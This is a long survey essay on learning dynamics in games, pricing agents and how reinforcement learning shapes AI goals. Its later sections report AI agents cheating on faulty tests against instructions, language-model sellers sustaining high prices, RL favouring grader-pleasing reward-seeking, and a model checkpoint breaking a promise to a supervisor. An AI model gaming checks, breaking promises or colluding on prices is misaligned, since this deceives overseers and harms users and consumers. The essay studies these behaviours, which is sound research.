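The distance from equilibrium is $V$, the relative entropy of a fair coin to $x$ plus that of a fair coin to $y$. The gradient of $V$ is $x - \tfrac12$ in the direction of $a$ and $y - \tfrac12$ in the direction of $b$, so each update is exactly at right angles to it. Since $V$ is shaped like a bowl, a straight step in that direction always increases $V$. $V$ is therefore not a Lyapunov function, which would fall at every step. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

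The averages still settle. Summing the first update over $T$ rounds shows that the average of $2y - 1$ equals the total change in $a$ divided by $T$. The swings in $a$ grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{2T}$, because $V$ rises noticeably only when one player is near 50%, and that happens less often as the circuits get longer. After 10,000 rounds the swings reach about 141, so the average of $y$ is within 0.7 percentage points of one half. But in most of those rounds, each player was almost certain to pick one particular side.

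An equilibrium model gives the right averages but does not show that each player is nearly always predictable. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) describes the same pattern when players learn from randomly drawn actions, with actual play gathering around fixed pairs of actions. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, list other learning rules whose averages converge while play diverges, cycles or becomes chaotic.

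Each player reacts to where the other was, which causes what a control engineer would call overshoot. One remedy is optimistic multiplicative weights, which adds a correction for the latest change in payoffs, much as a thermostat can avoid overshoot by switching off early. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, actual play under this method converges if the equilibrium is unique, according to *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021). But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that convergence can take arbitrarily long.

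### No rule that always reaches equilibrium

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule without memory guarantees stable convergence to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's present behaviour and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. A shop that knows its own profits and its rival's prices, but not its rival's costs, has to learn this way.

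One of their proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to 51% while the others stay at 50%. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. Because player 1's rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs, it must also leave player 1 at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%. The same argument applies to the other two players. All three diagonal entries in the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium are therefore zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires all of them to have negative real parts, so the equilibrium isn't stable.

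Hart and Mas-Colell point out that players who know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs have enough information to be in an equilibrium. The theorem shows that this information is not enough for them to reach one. A static model can't represent the difference between being in equilibrium and reaching it.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the condition about payoffs. It allows any continuous, deterministic rule that stays put at every Nash equilibrium, and requires a Lyapunov function that falls everywhere else and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. The counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed to the loop in this way, the rule would shrink the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, into a thin tube around the loop, which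 has one, and that is topologically impossible.

Both theorems leave gaps:

- Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, and they can reach Nash equilibria in special families of games, such as those where one player's gain is the other's loss.
- Randomness and memory help. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can almost surely reach an equilibrium without randomising, if the game has one.
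- The loop of equilibria is a numerical coincidence that almost no game has. In other games a player can compute an equilibrium and head straight for it, but the computation is the PPAD problem again. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has steps that are hard to compute, unless PPAD problems are easy.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* treats the right solution concept for interacting AI systems as an open question.

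### Leading a learner on

A player who knows an opponent's learning rule can treat it as a machine to steer. Deng, Schneider and Sivan studied this in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). A small game like theirs shows the idea. In each cell, the strategist's payoff comes before the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

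If the strategist announces a fixed mixture and the learner responds as well as it can, the strategist earns nothing. The strategist profits only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. But the learner prefers Middle to Right unless the strategist plays Up at least half the time, and at that rate the losses from Up cancel the gains from Down.

Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, which multiplicative weights nearly does in a long game. The strategist plays Up for 1,000 rounds. The learner settles on Left, and the totals reach 100 for Left, −1,000 for Middle and 0 for Right. The strategist then plays Down for 1,000 rounds. After 100 of these rounds, Left's total has fallen to zero, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best reply to Down, but its total doesn't climb back to zero until the end. The strategist earns 2 in each of the last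 900 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over all 2,000.

The learner has no external regret, because it earned 0 in total and no fixed action would have earned more. Its swap regret is 900, because it would have earned 900 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist can't exploit a learner without swap regret this way in the long run, because the strategist then earns no more than it could by announcing a fixed mixture of actions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), by Braverman, Mao and colleagues, had shown that a seller in repeated auctions can exploit a buyer whose learning rule favors the actions with the highest past totals. The seller makes high bids pay at first and overcharges for them later, capturing almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer.

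### Pricing programs that don't undercut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates pairs of sellers that set prices by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The sellers never communicated, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back, which looks like punishment for cheating on a cartel.

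Another explanation, which Hadfield and Koh summarise from Abada and Lambin, is that the programs explore too little. A shop that undercuts on a day when its rival happens to cut further earns nothing, and may not undercut again for a long time. When Abada and Lambin forced more exploration, prices moved towards the competitive level. Similarly, the inductive agents that kept cooperating did so because they never tested defection against a cooperator. The explanations are compatible, because a habit of punishment could survive when programs explore too little.

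Bichler and colleagues found evidence that prices can stay high without sellers punishing price cuts. They ran seven standard learning rules against each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. When both sellers used UCB, a rule that favours any price whose profit might still turn out to be high, prices stayed near the maximum. UCB learns only from its own profits, not the rival's price, so it has no explicit way to punish a price cut.

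Most other pairs did reach competitive prices, but slowly. Where neither rule used the rival's prices, the median time to reach them was 600,000 periods, or more than 1,600 years at one price a day. An equilibrium model would correctly predict the final prices but be wrong about the prices customers would actually pay.

Field data also suggest that interaction between agents matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both local rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Testing one station's software against a fixed rival could easily miss this effect.

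### Language models as sellers

Language models adapt much faster, because they can respond to a few lines of market history. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told agents built on DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
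| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened coordination, but a difference in size didn't, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

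Bichler and colleagues (October 2026) tested newer models than DeepSeek-R1, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found that how a seller connects the model to the market can matter more than the choice of model. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a price every period kept prices high against copies of themselves, leaving consumers with 15% of the gains from trade. Agents that read a summary of their own results every 25 or 50 periods and gave probabilities for a range of prices drove prices down through competition, leaving consumers with 95%. In a related market with differentiated products, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the rise in prices, while changing only the form of the answer made no difference.

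Hiding prices isn't a reliable remedy, however. In a single run, an agent with the full history faced one that couldn't see its rival's price. The informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales to charge a little less. Prices moved in cycles well above the competitive level. One run can't establish how often such cycles happen.

In another single run, a simple program competed with a language model. The program raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a day without sales. The language model began to match its price exactly. Each tie split the customers, which the program counted as a sale, so it raised its price and the language model followed. Both reached the maximum price in period 21 and stayed there. An engineer studying the program alone would miss this feedback, because they would treat the rival's price as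 an outside disturbance when the program's own price was driving it.

The summary-reading agents also took 71 to 72% of the combined profit against four standard learners over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. One of the four is guaranteed vanishing swap regret, but only in the long run, and 2,000 periods was too short for the guarantee to help. Learners that used the rival's prices to calculate what every other price would have earned did much better. One of them stayed just below a language model's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods.

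### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also change each other's behaviour when they aren't competing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer needed to pass.

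Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to a single line, given only to the teams, stating that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

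Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The models' weights never changed, so the agents adapted only through what they read. This adaptation could persist after the task ended. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 7 percentage points (39% against 32%).

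A simple equilibrium model would predict no such effect, because a teammate's cheat changes neither the rules nor what the tests accept. A game theorist could add that agents learn from the record what they can get away with. That explains part of the result, since agents copied an identical cheat far less often when the record labelled it as rejected. But 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Vaid's other explanation is that agents learn a working method of cheating from the record, which they can do from a rejected example as well as from an accepted one.

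Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. These figures are weaker evidence of copying than the controlled comparisons, because anything that tempts a whole neighbourhood to cheat would also produce clusters of cheaters. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 live agents in each network cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of them can't have copied it. Some may have reacted to honest failures, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail honestly, and none did with an empty record. On another problem, no agents in the networks cheated.

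A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured the 7% and might have concluded that agents mostly followed the rule. Feedback through the shared record, outside any single agent, raised that rate. The timing of corrections also mattered, as in any feedback loop with delay. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

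## Can the process that forms an agent's goals be modelled?

Rational choice theory and control theory both take the goal as given, so neither explains where a trained agent's goals come from. Training changes an agent's weights, and with them whatever goals it has, whereas the agents that copied cheats from a shared record changed their behaviour while their weights stayed the same. Some researchers model training as a kind of selection, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more common. Others describe the trained agent as a collection of parts with different aims.

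### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent's parameters. The agent may never observe this number, and after training there may be no reward at all. Bowling and colleagues worked out which goals a programmer can express as a reward, but an agent trained on such a reward may still acquire a different goal.

In a well-known case from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for reaching a coin, which lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both goals earned the same reward on every training level, so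 the reward did not favour the intended one.

The goal of getting a high score from the grader, the process that evaluates the agent's output, fits almost any training scheme. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can also earn high rewards without any concept of reward, by learning what works in each task.

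### Why a trait spreads

Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for studying why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the framework quantitatively describes the training pressures behind such changes, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines.

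The simplest pressure of this kind follows from the exponential rule for fine-tuning, which multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Suppose training gradually raises $\beta$ from zero. Let $z$ be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of answers that have it. Differentiating the rule gives

$$\frac{dp}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, r) = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

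where $\bar r_1$ is the average reward of answers with the trait and $\bar r_0$ the average of the others. The trait spreads if it goes together with reward, whether or not it causes the reward.

Suppose that in 20% of its replies, a shop's customer service program tells the customer, without checking, that it has solved their problem. Customers give a reward of 1 if they are satisfied and 0 if not. Nobody set out to reward unchecked claims, but replies that make them satisfy 80% of customers and the others satisfy 60%, so the trait initially spreads at a rate of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.032$ per unit of $\beta$. If all replies of the same type are equally likely to satisfy the customer, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of $e^{0.2\beta}$, and its share of replies reaches 65% at $\beta = 10$ and 93% at $\beta = 20$.

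Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a trait can't spread if the model never shows it. The model's behaviour before reinforcement learning therefore strongly affects which traits spread, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect of this kind.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) derives a similar law for language models trained on several objectives at once. To first order, an objective improves if its reward covaries positively with the combined score used in training. Lu and Jiang found that such training often improved some objectives while making others worse.

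A real network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) allows for this by giving more weight to differences between answers that the network's parameters can easily amplify. The resulting equation has the same form as the biologist Russell Lande's equation for evolution, in which the change in a population's average trait equals its heritable variation times the strength of selection. With only measurements taken before reinforcement learning, the equation explains why standard training makes a model's answers longer at first, and why different prompts and length limits reverse the trend.

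Selection can also act on whole copies of a model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training loops that keep the copies whose actions earn reward and drop the rest, and customers who give the next job to the copy that completed the last one. Selection depends only on how often each action earns reward in each situation. In a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, completing it earns reward in every situation, including those where a person would have wanted the agent to stop.

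### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that if the total amount of training stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. A small example shows why. Suppose a model starts with three ways of approaching a task:

- In 1% of attempts, it works out how the grader scores the task and aims for that. This earns 0.4 more than an ordinary attempt in every environment, and what the model learns from it in one environment carries over fully to the others.
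- In 10% of attempts, it uses a trick specific to that environment. This earns 0.5 more than an ordinary attempt, but learning the trick for one environment doesn't help in any other.
- In the remaining 89%, it makes an ordinary attempt.

The model gets 20 units of training, divided equally among $N$ environments. Under the exponential rule, the weight of reward-seeking grows from 0.01 to $0.01\,e^{0.4 \times 20}$, however many environments there are. The model practises each local trick in only one environment, so the trick's weight grows from 0.1 to $0.1\,e^{0.5 \times 20/N}$. The weight of ordinary attempts stays at 0.89.

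| Environments | Reward-seeking | Local trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Reward-seeking wins with ten environments even though the local trick yields more in each of them. This result depends heavily on how much learning carries over between environments. If only half of each gain from reward-seeking carried over, reward-seeking's share with ten environments would be 41%.

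An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also lets the model's skills improve. If $p$ is the chance of a reward-seeking attempt in some environment, $s$ the average reward of such attempts and $l$ the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Training can raise this by improving $s$ or $l$, or by changing $p$. In this model, ordinary gradient training changes the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to $p(1-p)(s-l)$. The change is therefore about 25 times smaller when the agent seeks reward in 1% of attempts than when it does so in half of them. While $p$ is still low, the local skill $l$ may catch up with $s$, which would remove the advantage of reward-seeking.

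The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for reward-seeking to win. *Physics of RL* finds that this relationship is nearly a straight line on log-log axes, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. This result assumes that reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well, and that local skills hardly transfer. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into just two types.

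A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments and isn't reward-seeking. Training in a variety of environments should favour any strategy that is useful in many of them, including careful work on the task the user intended. A researcher who predicts that reward-seeking will beat careful work has to show that graders often reward something other than careful work, or that a model learns to satisfy graders more easily than it learns to do the work.

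### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to help its user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Asking the model doesn't solve this, since a capable model may detect that the question is a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents written as though some claim about the grader were true.

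A single false belief would be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain programming style and adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers style $f$ and users who prefer the opposite style, and the documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Their measure is the difference in how often the copies use style $f$:

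$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

If 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's use style $f$, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of style, pair of authorities and direction. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed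 on the other two.

They also tested honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but needs the tool to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
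|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The experiment's main effect was therefore to make the model honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is still worrying, because such honesty may disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

The method also passed some tests on models whose aims the researchers knew. When they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, the gaps on short programming tasks favoured the authority each version was trained to please. On three harder evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points,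 compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the average gap only from 2 points to 15.

A rising gap could also mean that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none accounted for the results. But the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but the o3 experiment can't be used to check because it compared stages of one run. Researchers would have to train the same model on different numbers of environments while keeping the total amount of training the same.

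The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or want one so that developers leave its other goals unchanged. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both reasons, although a model with the second reason would not need to please a grader that could no longer affect its other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself, and carry different risks.

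### Goals left over from earlier training

Selection models explain which traits spread, but developers also want to know what a system will pursue in situations it never met in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small networks that move through mazes. They rewarded each network for reaching one object, such as a red cross, and rewarded many of them for reaching a different object in a second stage. They then placed the 298 trained agents in mazes with pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never been trained to reach, and recorded which object each agent went to first.

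They explain the choices by giving each colour and shape a value, which training adjusts. An object's value $v$ is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises $v$ towards a fixed level $V$. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, each of the object's two features takes half of the correction:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{V - v}{2}$$

Suppose $V$ is 6 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 3 each. If the second stage uses a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 3. Training splits the remaining 3 equally between its two features, so "cross" rises to 4.5 and "black" to 1.5. "Red" keeps its value of 3, since the second stage contained nothing red. Given a choice between a red diamond and a black one, the agent then favours red by odds of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1, although it was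 most recently trained on black.

The real agents showed all three effects. Values from the first stage persisted, a feature that appeared in both stages became more valuable, and its presence kept the agent from learning to value the new feature. The full model uses the same 57 numbers for all 298 agents to predict their choices from their training histories, while each network has 4.8 million parameters. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two.

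However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. These mazes also have few features, which are easy to list, whereas nobody knows which features to include for a language model.

### Agents made of parts

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, treats goals as a collection of habits, called shards, that past rewards have strengthened and particular contexts trigger. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of a robot that grabs rubbish whenever its rubbish detector responds near the centre of its view. The robot doesn't compare possible futures by how much rubbish they contain.

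We can write a simple version of the idea as

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i c_i\, v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is how strongly shard $i$ favours action $a$, and $c_i$ is how active the current context makes the shard. Suppose one shard favours picking up rubbish with a strength of 3, and another favours recharging with a strength of 2. If the robot sees the rubbish, both shards are fully active and it picks the rubbish up. If it only remembers where the rubbish is, the first shard may be half active, with a score of 1.5, so the robot recharges. A single utility function over outcomes predicts the same choice both times, as long as the robot knows equally well where the rubbish is and needs the same effort to reach it.

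Shard theory also predicts that someone who finds a shard inside a network could weaken that goal and leave the others intact. In 2023, Turner and several other researchers found evidence for something similar in a network trained to solve mazes. The network pursued different goals in different contexts, and they could partly redirect it by changing a few internal channels that tracked the location of one goal.

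Richard Ngo proposes a theory in which an intelligent agent is a coalition of smaller agents. These have their own beliefs and goals, and they reach decisions by methods such as bargaining, voting or auctions. The auction that produces a boundedly rational inductive agent is formally similar, although its bidders are fixed rules and needn't have goals.

Coalitions can explain gaps in an agent's preferences. The agent that couldn't rank a city flat against a seaside flat with parking could be a coalition of two members. Both like parking, but one prefers the seaside and the other the city, and either can veto a swap. The coalition therefore keeps whichever flat it starts with, even if the other flat gains a small bonus. Because the bonus doesn't change the choice, this is a true preferential gap, which no single utility function over flats can produce.

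But some coalitions behave exactly like a single maximiser. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the members and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group always follows unanimous preferences, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Coalitional agency therefore predicts different behaviour from a single maximiser's only if the members can veto decisions, disagree about probabilities, or gain and lose influence, or if the coalition departs from Harsanyi's conditions in some other way.

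Critics object that neither theory has produced formal tests. Researchers have no agreed way to count the shards or members in a trained network, and no accepted equation for how their influence changes. If a theorist can add a new shard for every context, the theory fits any behaviour, just as a utility function over whole histories does. Some language models' fitted preferences change between questionnaires and games, roughly as shard theory would suggest, but the theory didn't predict which situations would produce which preferences.

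Brown and Young come closer to testing shard theory, although that wasn't their aim. Their results support the claims that rewards attach value to particular features and that early values persist, but not the claim that context changes which values apply, since each agent's feature values stay fixed after training. An agent built from separate habits can therefore still have something close to a single utility function.

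### Does training make agents coherent?

A defender of the single utility function could reply that an agent's separate habits matter less as training continues. If one habit makes a robot walk towards the rubbish and another makes it turn back to its charger halfway, it gets less reward than a robot that finishes either job. Training should therefore remove such conflicts and leave an agent that acts as if it had one goal.

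Some evidence supports this. For each maze agent, Brown and Young fitted one score per object to the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger language models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to the pursuit of good results in training and evaluations.

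None of these findings shows how one agent's coherence changes during training. The o3 experiment does compare stages of a run, and the late checkpoint's behaviour depended more consistently on beliefs about the grader. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model may think about graders in coding tasks and rely on its sense of what users like in ordinary conversation. Its goals would then be context-dependent, and more training on code could strengthen one of them without merging the two.

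The argument from wasted reward also applies only to conflicts that reduce reward during training. In the maze example, the second stage had no red objects, so the leftover value of "red" did not reduce the agent's reward, and training created no pressure to remove it. More varied training would expose more of these conflicts, but if the grader rewarded conflicting goals in different contexts, an agent could keep both and still earn full reward.

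Even a coherent agent may have an unintended goal. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times, letting it choose its own rewards from 0 to 9. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two requests for a rating. The runs produced 60 somewhat different personas, each largely consistent in its answers. One professed love for the universe, and another was loyal to the Communist Party. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model's answers about itself are weak evidence of its goals. But if small random differences can lead to such different results, a model of the training process may have to predict a range of goals instead of a single one.

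## What must a theory of such agents capture, and how could it be tested?

A model of how training forms an agent's goals assumes that the trained system has goals. But we can describe anything, even a rock, as pursuing a goal, so a theory of agents needs a way to tell when that description is worth using. Researchers have proposed several tests, which give different results even for systems as simple as a thermostat.

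### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it works as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act to further those desires. We start by assuming perfect rationality and "revise downward" when the predictions fail.

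People who play against a chess program use the intentional stance. They expect the program to leave a knight alone if taking it would lose a rook, and need to know nothing about its code. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a description true and not just convenient. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. A picture made of 900 dots might consist of ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, with a few exceptions. Stating the rule and the exceptions takes less space than listing every dot, so the pattern is real. A random picture has no such description. Beliefs and desires are real in the same way if they summarise what a system does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies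 this to current AI, arguing that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, that is at least good evidence that the system is an intentional agent.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the idea into a calculation. They compare two sets of models of the same behaviour. A "device" model maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" model specifies a goal and derives the actions from it. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the average probabilities that the two sets give to the observed actions, and both sets start out equally credible, then

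$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move from the previous move and whatever is directly in front of them. The agents head for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation:

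| What the triangle does | $-\ln M_d$ | $-\ln M_g$ | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route favours the agent model by about 940 to 1. The detour favours it even more strongly, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would seldom get there. Switching balloons counts as agency only because Orseau and colleagues let their agents change goals occasionally. Without that allowance, the agent score is 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device.

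The result also depends on the observer's computing power. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. An observer with unlimited computing power could count a program that simulates agents as a device. The device description would then never be much longer than the agent description, and the distinction would nearly disappear. We need the intentional stance partly because our own computing power is limited.

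### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident. They propose a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

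"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy row of three squares and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has had a chance to learn this, it should start going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to reduce the flow of water through a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe became wider.

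A thermostat fails the causal test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but usually not the frozen policy that results. The two tests therefore give different results for AlphaGo's network, which Orseau and colleagues present as a strong case for the intentional stance. A language model also has frozen weights, but it could pass the causal test if it changed its plan after reading that its actions now had different effects.

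The shop's stock loop fails the causal test. If the product became a status symbol that sold better at higher prices, the loop would still raise the price whenever stock ran low, which would empty the shelves faster. A program that re-estimated how customers respond to price would reverse the rule. The causal test therefore comes close to the definition of an adaptive agent, whereas the comparison with devices also applies to fixed policies.

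A researcher can write the same causal model with or without separate variables for its mechanisms, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) shows that the causal test finds an agent in one version but not in the other. The paper proposes instead to measure how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising some utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also object to such measures. A mouse that eats a piece of cheese in a maze may want that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. They conclude that such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

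### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise this point. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. In their view, an observer has to make a choice before checking any of these conditions:

- The boundary of a learning program may or may not include its random number generator, and quantities such as its optimal policy can depend on which we choose.
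- Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model.
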